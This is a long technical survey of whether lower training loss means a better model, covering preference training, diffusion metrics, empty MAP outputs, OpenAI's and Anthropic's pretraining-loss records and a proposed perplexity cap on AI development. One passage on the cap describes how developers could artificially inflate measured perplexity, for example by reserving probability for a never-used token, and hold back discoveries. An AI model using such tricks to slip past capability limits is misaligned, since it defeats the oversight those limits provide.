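Researchers disagree about whether displacement is a defect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one DPO step on a single pair makes the better answer likelier and the worse one less likely, but also makes answers similar to the better one likelier. In a large dataset, these side effects may add up to make preferred answers less likely, particularly when the two answers in a pair are similar. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues instead that this drop is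 part of learning to follow open-ended instructions, because when many answers are good, a model has to move probability away from the few that used to be likeliest.

There is also some evidence that higher likelihood goes with better results. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO settings on agents that handle customer requests by calling software tools. For choosing among saved models, whether correct responses had gained probability was more informative than the gap between correct and incorrect ones. Although Shi and colleagues found that the highest likelihoods didn't give the best chatbots, models with higher likelihoods recalled facts better on two quiz datasets.

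The difference may come from how many good answers a question has. If there is only one, a model that gives it a lower probability will be wrong more often. But a model answering a question with thousands of good answers can give a lower probability to the one in the dataset and still produce a good answer every time.

### Image models that predict pixels badly and draw well

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers train one by adding noise of varying strength to real images and having a neural network learn to predict the noise. A particular weighting of the squared errors across noise levels gives an upper bound on the NLL. Other weightings have the same ideal solution, but they make a network of limited size more accurate at some noise levels and less accurate at others.

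Researchers report the NLL of images in bits per colour value. A 32 × 32 pixel image has 3,072 such values, each with 256 possible levels, so a model that treats all levels as equally likely has an NLL of 8 bits per value.

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of features. If the features have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, then

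FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a single feature this is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², with s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. Lower is better.

An image model's NLL can change a lot without visibly changing its images. Suppose one model treats the last binary digit of every colour value as a coin toss, and another correctly gives one of the two options a 90% chance. The second model's NLL is lower by 0.53 bits per value, although nobody can see a change of one level in 256.

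Generating bad images can also raise a model's NLL very little. If a model generates excellent images 1% of the time and pure static 99% of the time, its NLL is at most log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits per image (0.002 bits per colour value) higher than that of a model that always generates the excellent ones.

When a network can't match the data exactly, maximising likelihood also tends to spread its probability too widely, as it did for the HMM guides. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Direct Discriminative Optimization* that this can make an image model's samples blurry.

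Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, list NLL and FID for many models on CIFAR-10. Among the 12 results with both numbers, the rank correlation between the two is −0.65, so models that predict pixels better tend to have worse FIDs. Many of these models were designed for only one of the two measures, which may exaggerate the conflict. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that papers calculate NLL in different ways, so one should compare their figures cautiously.

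Comparisons within a single study are safer. In *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested EDM, a model built for image quality, and VDM, a model built for likelihood. They also tried using EDM for the noisier steps and VDM for the last ones, where the remaining noise is almost imperceptible. The table also includes the results that Shen and colleagues list for W-PCDM, a model trained with each of the two weightings.

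| CIFAR-10 model | NLL (bits per value) | FID | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-PCDM, VDM's weighting | 2.35 | 6.23 | Shen and colleagues |
| W-PCDM, EDM's weighting | 10.31 | 2.42 | Shen and colleagues |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 | Esfandiari and colleagues |
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 | Esfandiari and colleagues |
| EDM, then VDM | 2.63 | 2.01 | Esfandiari and colleagues |

Changing only the weighting made W-PCDM's FID much better and its NLL far worse. The NLL of 10.31 bits suggests that its predictions are worse than treating all 256 levels as equally likely, though this figure is probably an upper bound on the true NLL.

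The combined model matches or beats both its parts on both measures. On a second set of images, ImageNet32, it equalled VDM's NLL of 3.72 and had a FID of 6.58, better than EDM (7.38) or VDM (9.85). The overall structure of an image forms while there is still a lot of noise, and the exact pixel values, which dominate the NLL, are set at the end. Low NLL and low FID are therefore compatible, at least in a system that uses two networks. But Esfandiari and colleagues had to find the best switching point by trial, and on CIFAR-10, switching much earlier raised the FID to between 4 and 8.

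Further training on the original loss may not improve the images. When Zheng and colleagues continued EDM's training, its FID didn't improve, and in one version it got worse. They acknowledge that EDM was already extremely well optimised. EDM's loss is also weighted, so it isn't exactly NLL, and the result is weaker evidence against likelihood than they suggest.

They had more success with a loss much like DPO's. The model learns to distinguish real images from ones generated by a frozen copy of itself, using ln [p(x)/p₀(x)] as the evidence that image x is real, where p is the model being trained and p₀ is the frozen copy. This lowered EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 from 1.97 to 1.38 without human comparisons.

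But this loss isn't safe to minimise fully either. For the settings they used, the minimiser is proportional to

p₀(x) × [p_data(x)/p₀(x)]^(1/β)

with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose some kind of image is 10% more common in the data than in the frozen copy's output. At β = 0.1, the minimiser gives it 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times the weight it had in the copy, far more than the data justify. Zheng and colleagues note that the loss is useful early in training but doesn't lead to the data distribution in the end. They therefore trained in short rounds, kept the best model from each, and used it as the next frozen copy.

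### Is FID the better judge?

None of these comparisons used human judgments of the images, so they only compare one proxy with another. FID uses only the means and covariances of the features. If a feature is always −1 or 1 in real images, half the time each, and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in generated ones, it adds nothing to the FID, even though the two distributions are very different.

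FID also depends on details that have little to do with how good each image looks. Zheng and colleagues found it crucial on ImageNet to generate exactly the same number of images for each category. VDM's original paper reports an FID of 7.41 on CIFAR-10, but Esfandiari and colleagues measured 9.37 using a different procedure to generate the images.

*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that averaging the predictions of several diffusion models did little to improve measures of image quality. When the researchers added noise to a model's predictions, FID didn't change in step with the training loss. They conclude that intuitive readings of changes in FID "can be misleading". This weakens the case against NLL, since flaws in FID may explain some of the disagreement between the two. The examples with invisible digits and static still count against NLL as a measure of appearance,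 because they don't involve FID.

### Why the most likely text can be empty

A language model can produce text by sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, or by search, which looks for the whole text with the highest probability. Search often returns an empty text, though one might expect it to give the best one.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good replies, all equally common, and 1% of the training examples are blank by mistake. A model that fits these data perfectly gives the blank reply a probability of 1% and each good reply 0.099%. The blank reply is therefore about ten times as likely as any single good reply, even though 99% of the model's samples are good.

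Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's Not Dead Yet* how quickly this gets worse as the number of good answers grows. They suppose that a share ε of the training examples has been replaced by one of ten bad outputs. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, a bad output becomes the most likely one only when ε exceeds a third. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, an ε of one in a billion makes each bad output about 10²⁰ times as likely as any particular good abstract.

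Sampling has the opposite weakness. Take a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sample contains ten misspellings on average, but the most likely stories contain none. Only about one sample in 38,000 would be free of errors. (The paper gives the chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelled.)

Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search to find the most likely outputs of five real models.

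| Model | Inputs for which the most likely output is empty |
|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 trained on short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA trained to follow instructions) | 16% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA trained for chat) | 7.7% |

For one Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation has a log-probability of −7.91. A good translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", is 12 tokens (words or word fragments) long and has a log-probability of −9.60. The empty translation is therefore about five times as likely as the good one, but sampling would produce it only about once in 2,700 tries.

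The most likely translation was empty more often for longer source texts, even though the probability of an empty translation fell with length. This would be expected if the number of good translations grows faster than the probability of an empty one falls. Alpaca and Guanaco, whose training data always contain a full reply, had fewer empty outputs than LLaMA. However, Yoshida and colleagues didn't trace any empty output to particular training examples, and a model that wrongly gives empty outputs a tiny probability would behave the same way.

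### Searching among outputs that meet a condition

If a few bad outputs are the problem, one can exclude them and search among the rest. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most likely output with a given attribute, starting with length. For the translation and story models, the most likely text of a given length was almost always fluent and relevant if that length allowed a full sentence. They judged this by reading examples, and exact search took too much computation to go beyond 12 tokens.

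For longer texts they adapted beam search, which builds a text word by word and keeps only a few of the best partial versions at each step. Ordinary beam search ranks these versions by log-likelihood. The new version adds ln c to that score, where c is a classifier's estimate of the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. This uses Bayes' rule in the same way as controllable generation, but searches for a maximum instead of sampling.

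They compared this with ordinary beam search, which kept five partial translations at a time and was cut off at the required length. When that length matched a human translation's, the new method found a likelier translation for 62.5% of sentences and a less likely one for 26.4%. Its average score on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to human translations, was 63.9, compared with 59.9 for beam search. The new method had the higher BLEURT score in all ten combinations of length and search width they tried, but there was little difference in BLEU, a simpler overlap score. Higher likelihood and better text therefore mostly went together once the condition had excluded the blanks.

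Length isn't enough as the attribute for LLaMA-7B, because the model's most likely output is sometimes a copy of the prompt. Yoshida and colleagues therefore used a reward model's rating of "good" instead. Across 248 prompts, the new search beat ordinary beam search on 64.9% and lost on 18.1%. When they excluded prompts where beam search gave an empty reply, the new search still won on 59.9% and lost on 19%.

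The evidence for LLaMA is weaker than for translation, because the reward model that trained the classifier also scored the results. One of the paper's examples shows the danger. Given a request to translate "I love machine learning" into five languages, ordinary beam search produced nothing. The new search produced five translations of "My eyes are clear", which the paper calls correct.

### Where each problem lies

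In preference training, the main problem is that the loss rewards a gap in probability between two answers but doesn't control where the remaining probability goes. Developers can change the loss, or evaluate finished answers to decide when to stop training. For images, the choice of metric matters more. NLL mostly measures fine pixel detail and FID measures broader features, so a model can look good on one and bad on the other, and the weighting of the loss determines which one improves. For empty texts, the method of choosing outputs is enough to cause the failure. The same model, with the same loss and metric, can return an empty text when searching for the most likely output and a sensible reply when sampling.

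## Does a lower pretraining loss make a more capable language model?

In preference training and image generation, lowering the loss further often stopped helping or made the result worse. People most expect a lower loss to help in pretraining, where a developer trains a language model to predict each next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge collection of text. The loss is the average NLL per token. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and programming. The target is how well the finished model does its tasks, but the pretraining loss measures only the base model.

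### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks pretraining loss and capability are closely linked. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. To support this, OpenAI released the losses (also called log-perplexities) of its base models since GPT-3.5, which companies rarely publish. All were measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures.

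| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links it to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative" abilities (a forecast) |

The differences in loss look small because they are per token. Over 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text about 3.3 million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

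Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it still tracks the performance people perceive. The record is good evidence that lower loss and greater ability go together over a wide range. We can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the lower loss, because newer models also had better post-training. OpenAI also matched losses to abilities after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

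### The sudden fall in 2026

The losses fell faster after February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

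A steady expansion of training wouldn't produce this pattern. The standard formula for pretraining loss, known as a scaling law, is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted it to small models and got E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. With these constants, a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens has a loss of 2.71. Multiplying both numbers by ten, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, lowers it to 1.95. Doing the same again lowers it only to 1.63. These larger sizes lie far outside the range of the fit, but the shape of the formula makes the point. Each further expansion buys less, so the loss should fall more and more slowly unless the methods also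 improve.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. METR warns against comparing the two companies' losses directly because they are measured on different data.

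The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible. He also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 then has the same total NLL spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token is 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve understates the progress before 2026 and overstates the acceleration.

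Ord also objects that recent models train more on code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the perplexity of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on code, web text and miscellaneous other data. The three measures correlated strongly, which suggests that testing on code rather than other text matters little. But OpenAI's models may differ from these in how much code they train on.

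As for the cause, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in March 2026, two years of ordinary research progress arrived at once. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. METR's own comparison with Anthropic is consistent with this explanation. METR suggests that OpenAI's acceleration looks sharper partly because OpenAI's loss had been relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

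### Do different routes to the same loss give the same result?

OpenAI's record mixes many changes, so a controlled experiment is more informative. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text. They then extended training either by repeating the same text or by having a second language model paraphrase each document, for example as questions and answers or as a table.

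A repeated token is worth only a fraction η of a fresh one, so the formula replaces D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated tokens. The fraction shrinks as D′ grows. For a model with 600 million parameters, the fitted formula implies that five passes through 12 billion tokens give about the same loss as one pass through 42 billion fresh ones, about 2.42.

Qin and colleagues found that runs from every data strategy and scale lay on one curve of benchmark performance against validation loss, the loss on held-out text. At a given loss, benchmark performance didn't depend on whether the loss came from more parameters, fresh text, repetition or paraphrases. Among these models, claim (a) from the first section, that the model with the lower loss is better on the target, is close to true.

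However, these models shared an architecture and a source of training text, and the held-out text came from that source too. The experiments also covered only pretraining, so they don't show what happens when developers train the models further.

### When the model with the higher loss wins

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, by an amount that depends on a setting called λ. With a learning rate of 0.001, the usual λ of 0.1 removes 0.01% of each parameter per step, and a λ of 1 removes 0.1%. Developers usually choose λ by the loss of the base model. Han and colleagues pretrained models with different values of λ and fine-tuned each one on a range of tasks. They then compared the λ that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning with the λ that gave the best results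 afterward. The table gives the results for six reasoning tasks.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for the loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model that did best after fine-tuning had a slightly higher pretraining loss than the lowest in its group. The argument from the second section applies with λ in place of the model's parameters, so there is no reason to expect the λ that gives the lowest pretraining loss to also give the best result after fine-tuning.

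The table is also fairly favourable to choosing λ by loss. In the four groups with 20 tokens per parameter, this moves λ well above the usual 0.1, which is the right direction. The last group is the only one where choosing by loss leaves λ at 0.1 even though a higher value works better. Developers now usually train for far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the last group may be the most relevant to practice, but it covers one model size and only a few values of λ.

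The loss doesn't measure a model's ability to learn from further training, which Han and colleagues call plasticity. They found that stronger weight decay made the model's internal representations easier to separate with straight boundaries and reduced overfitting, and they suggest that these changes help the model adapt.

Pretraining for longer can also reduce this ability. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the language model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters, including random noise.

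Suppose fine-tuning moves two models' parameters by the same distance and damages some of what they had learned. The loss of the model with less pretraining rises from 2.50 to 2.60. The model with more pretraining is more sensitive to the change, and its loss rises from 2.45 to 2.65, so it is the worse model after fine-tuning despite having been the better one before. This is overshoot, where the amount of optimisation is the length of pretraining, and it appears only when someone measures the target after fine-tuning. The amount of pretraining that gives the best fine-tuned model also depends on how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, so with a gentler method that amount might be larger.

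Other exceptions don't involve fine-tuning. In a comparison from January 2026, a wide, shallow language model reached a lower loss than a deep, narrow one but did slightly worse on tasks. A deep network can carry out more steps in sequence, which may help more with some tasks than with predicting the average token. In August 2026, researchers comparing small models found a case where lower loss brought no gain on tasks. In November 2026, the loss of a model trained on brain signals fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%.

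### Why close comparisons are unreliable

Most of these exceptions involve small differences in loss, whereas OpenAI's record covers four years of progress. A simple simulation shows how the same relationship can produce both kinds of result. Suppose a model's benchmark score falls by 100 points for each additional nat of loss, and that design details such as depth or weight decay add a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points.

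Among models with losses spread evenly between 2 and 3, the correlation between loss and score is −0.995, so a graph of score against loss is almost a straight line. If two of these models differ in loss by 0.02, the one with the lower loss should score 2 points higher on average. But the design effects differ by more than 4 points in a typical pair, so the model with the lower loss has the worse score 32% of the time. If the losses differ by 0.2, this happens only about once in a million pairs.

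Measurement noise also makes it harder to tell whether a model's accuracy has changed. For the brain-signal model, a drop of two percentage points would reach two standard errors only with about 5,000 independent test cases per version. With fewer cases, the drop may be due to chance. Scores on some language benchmarks also vary a lot between versions of the same model saved a short time apart.

Many tests are also too hard for small models. On 1,000 questions with four options each, a model that guesses scores 25% on average with a standard error of 1.4 points, so two guessing models will often differ by two points by chance. A small model's loss can keep falling as it learns spelling, grammar and common phrases, but these don't help it answer an exam question about chemistry. A lower loss may therefore not visibly raise the score until the model is good enough to beat guessing.

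Noise is unlikely to explain the benefit of weight decay above the usual 0.1, because Han and colleagues found that benefit in two model families, several model sizes and twelve tasks. But the models with more weight decay had only slightly higher loss than the models they beat. None of these results suggests that a model with GPT-3.5's loss would beat one with GPT-4's after similar post-training.

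### The same loss with very different abilities

Changes made after pretraining can outweigh much larger differences in loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

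To compare finished models, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 both score higher. OpenAI trained these two reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to that training. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

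Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one whose loss is lower by 0.028 scores 10 points higher. A lower loss goes with a lower score only when we compare models with different post-training. Two models aren't enough to establish a rate, but if this one held generally, matching o3's lead over GPT-4o through pretraining alone would require the loss to fall by about another 0.06. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, that would have taken nearly three years.

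Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". In other words, a model with a low loss will be at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be even more capable. This fits the table. It isn't a strict rule, since the model that Springer and colleagues pretrained for longer ended up less capable, and a developer can do the post-training badly.

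In 2026, base-model loss began to fall several times faster. METR expected this loss to reflect at least some aspects of intelligence, so capability measures should have sped up too, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. Reasoning also helps to explain this mismatch.

Earlier, capability had risen while the pretraining loss fell very little. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet on Epoch AI's version of the index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December. Over those eight months, METR's trend line for the loss falls by only 0.014.

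In a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, three of its researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work towards an answer. The indexes don't limit how many tokens a model uses, so both abilities raise the scores, but only better prediction lowers the loss. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI makes a similar point, that reasoning step by step doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

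This easily explains the years when scores rose and the loss hardly moved, but it explains 2026 less well. For the indexes to stay on their old trend while prediction improved several times faster, progress in using tokens would have had to slow at about the same time. That could have happened if OpenAI moved its effort from reasoning to pretraining, but the note offers its explanation only as a possibility.

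### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the perplexity of each one's base model on text that appeared after all the models' training data, corrected for their different tokenizers, and fitted a formula of this kind:

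ECI score = constant − b × log-perplexity + c × release date in years

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of the constant c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have base models with the same perplexity and one is released a year later, the later one should therefore score about 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so open-weight models at a fixed perplexity improved about half as fast as the best ones (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%).

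The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. Using only one developer's models could change it more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

About half the progress disappears when perplexity is held constant, so perplexity matters a great deal, but someone who tracked only perplexity would miss the other half.

Post-training may not have produced all of the 6.9 points. The release date captures everything that improved over time except perplexity, and that could include pretraining data that make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text. All 19 models were also reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from adding reasoning. OpenAI's figures include that jump. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, the score rose 22 points at practically the same loss. That is about 24 points a year, more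 than three times Ivanov's rate. The share of progress that comes from outside pretraining probably varies a lot between periods.

### What would a cap on perplexity do?

These numbers matter for policy because Pachocki wants to use perplexity to control the pace of AI development. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross them until they reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

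If Ivanov's result applied to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity alone would slow progress to 52% of its current speed, so models would gain 6.9 points a year instead of 13.3. Ivanov concludes that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with an interval from about a third to three quarters of the current speed. He thinks this could still be worthwhile, but calls it far from certain that the result transfers, especially since developers under a cap would put all their effort into other methods.

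A shift like that would make progress faster than 52%. Progress could also be slower than that, because some past gains from post-training may have depended on better base models. It is unclear how much post-training can achieve without better pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

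A cap would also give developers a reason to raise perplexity artificially. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to train a model to put 10% of its probability on a token that never occurs in real text. This multiplies every other probability by 0.9 and adds 0.105 to the loss per token, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of about 0.81. Ignoring the useless token restores the original model.

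Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would probably catch blatant cheating, but some cases would be hard to judge. For example, a company might have good reasons to train on a goal other than predicting the next token, and so end up with a worse perplexity. They also worry that developers could make discoveries during the cap without using them, so capabilities could catch up very quickly if the cap ended or someone broke it. They would still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research into better pretraining methods.

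Kaplan has three objections to a limit based on loss alone. First, such a limit ignores the gains from reinforcement learning. Second, developers can shift the loss by changing the training data or the format of the test. Third, the limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. OpenAI's models illustrate the first objection, since a cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149.

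According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead track an index of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But such an index measures only the abilities that post-training has already brought out. The loss fell sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in the indexes. If the base models really improved that much, better post-training may later bring out abilities that the indexes don't yet reflect. A sudden fall in loss could then be an early warning of those abilities.

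## What does average loss miss when a model is sampled many times?

The last section showed that models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ a lot after further training. One possible reason is that the loss is an average. Someone who can check answers, for example by running a program's tests, can draw N answers from a model and keep one that passes. Reinforcement learning also draws several answers to each question and reinforces the good ones. Both methods need only one right answer among the N draws, so their success depends on how often the model makes right answers too rare to appear in N draws.

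The usual measure is pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of N sampled answers is right. Suppose every question has one right answer, which the data source always gives. Suppose also that 90% of questions are of a common kind and 10% are of a rare kind.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer, common questions | 95% | 33.3% |
| Chance of the right answer, rare questions | 0.1% | 33.3% |
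| Average NLL | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Pass@1 | 85.5% | 33.3% |
| Pass@16 | 90.2% | 99.8% |

Model A has the lower loss and is much better with a single draw. But it needs about 1,000 draws to find the right answer to a rare question, so 15 extra draws add less than five points. Model B overtakes it at the sixth draw.

### The mean and the tail

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. Let p(x) be the probability that the data source gives to a whole response x, and let q(x) be the model's probability for it, both for the same prompt. Then

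Cov_N = the chance, for x drawn from p, that p(x)/q(x) ≥ N

A low value is good. If Cov₁₀ is 3%, then 3% of what the source produces is at least ten times rarer in the model's output than in the source's.

The KL divergence is the mean of ln [p(x)/q(x)] over the data, and the coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of the data for which that logarithm is at least ln N. For model A, the logarithm is 0.05 on common questions and 6.9 on rare ones. For model B, it is always 1.1. Model A therefore has the lower mean but worse coverage at N = 10, where its profile is 10% and model B's is 0. At N = 2, model B has worse coverage, because its profile is 100% and model A's is still 10%. Which model has better coverage depends on how many draws one can make.

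The profile is closely tied to the success of best-of-N. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M ln(1/ε) draws bring the expected reward within Cov_M + ε of the data source's expected reward. For model B, with M = 10 and ε = 1%, 93 draws are enough for best-of-N to give the right answer at least 99% of the time.

Conversely, for some tasks best-of-N must fall short of the source by at least half of Cov₂ₙ. Suppose that only the responses the model makes at least 2N times too rare earn a reward. The source produces one of these with probability Cov₂ₙ. A single draw from the model does so with probability at most Cov₂ₙ/(2N), so N draws succeed with probability at most Cov₂ₙ/2. This is a worst case, since these responses may not be the ones a user needs.

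All this compares the model with its data, which may be poor. If only a tenth of the source's responses are correct, a profile of ε at N/10 guarantees only that the error is at most about 10ε.

### Why a low KL divergence guarantees so little

A low mean does put some limit on the tail. For N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

The proof uses the ratio r = p(x)/q(x). The average of 1/r over the data is at most 1, because the model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The KL divergence is therefore at least the average of ln r − 1 + 1/r. This expression is never negative, and it exceeds ln N − 1 = ln(N/e) whenever r is at least N, so the neglected responses alone contribute at least Cov_N × ln(N/e) to the average.

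The inequality's upper bound is sometimes close to the true value. If the source produces an outcome 10% of the time and the model assigns it a probability of 0.1%, Cov₁₀₀ is 10% and the bound is 10.2%. For model B, however, the bound on Cov₁₀ is 84%, and the true value is 0.

The bigger problem is that the KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it usually grows with the response's length. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.01 nats per token higher than that of the best possible model. For responses of 100 tokens, the KL divergence is 1 nat, and the inequality guarantees a profile of 10% only when N is at least 60,000. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence is 10 nats, and N has to be at least about 7 × 10⁴³.

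Yet an average of 10 nats can arise in very different ways. A model might make every response 22,000 times too rare, in which case a few draws are useless. Or it might make 1% of responses e¹⁰⁰⁰ times too rare and the others about right, in which case a few draws work for 99% of the data.

In an experiment of the second kind, Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to read a list of a graph's connections and write a path from a start to a finish. Only one path was possible in 94% of the graphs. In 5%, half the graph's layers offered a choice of two nodes, and the source chose by a rule too difficult for the model to learn. In the remaining 1%, the source chose at random. As the number of graph layers went from 8 to 16 to 24, the KL divergence at the end of training rose proportionally, but the profile at N = 16 hardly changed.

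The difficult graphs can account for this. A model that writes valid paths but guesses at each choice makes the source's path 16 times too rare with 8 layers, 256 times with 16 and 4,096 times with 24. These graphs add 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 nats to the KL divergence, respectively. But they add 5% to Cov₁₆ in all three cases, because Cov₁₆ counts a response once, however rare it is.

### Why likelihood training finds rare responses anyway

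A low KL divergence is probably not the only way to get good coverage, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why sampling from language models works. Chen, Huang and colleagues start with a source that produces a 1 with probability 1% and a 0 otherwise, and a model whose only parameter is the probability of a 1. Maximum likelihood sets this parameter to the frequency of 1s in the sample.

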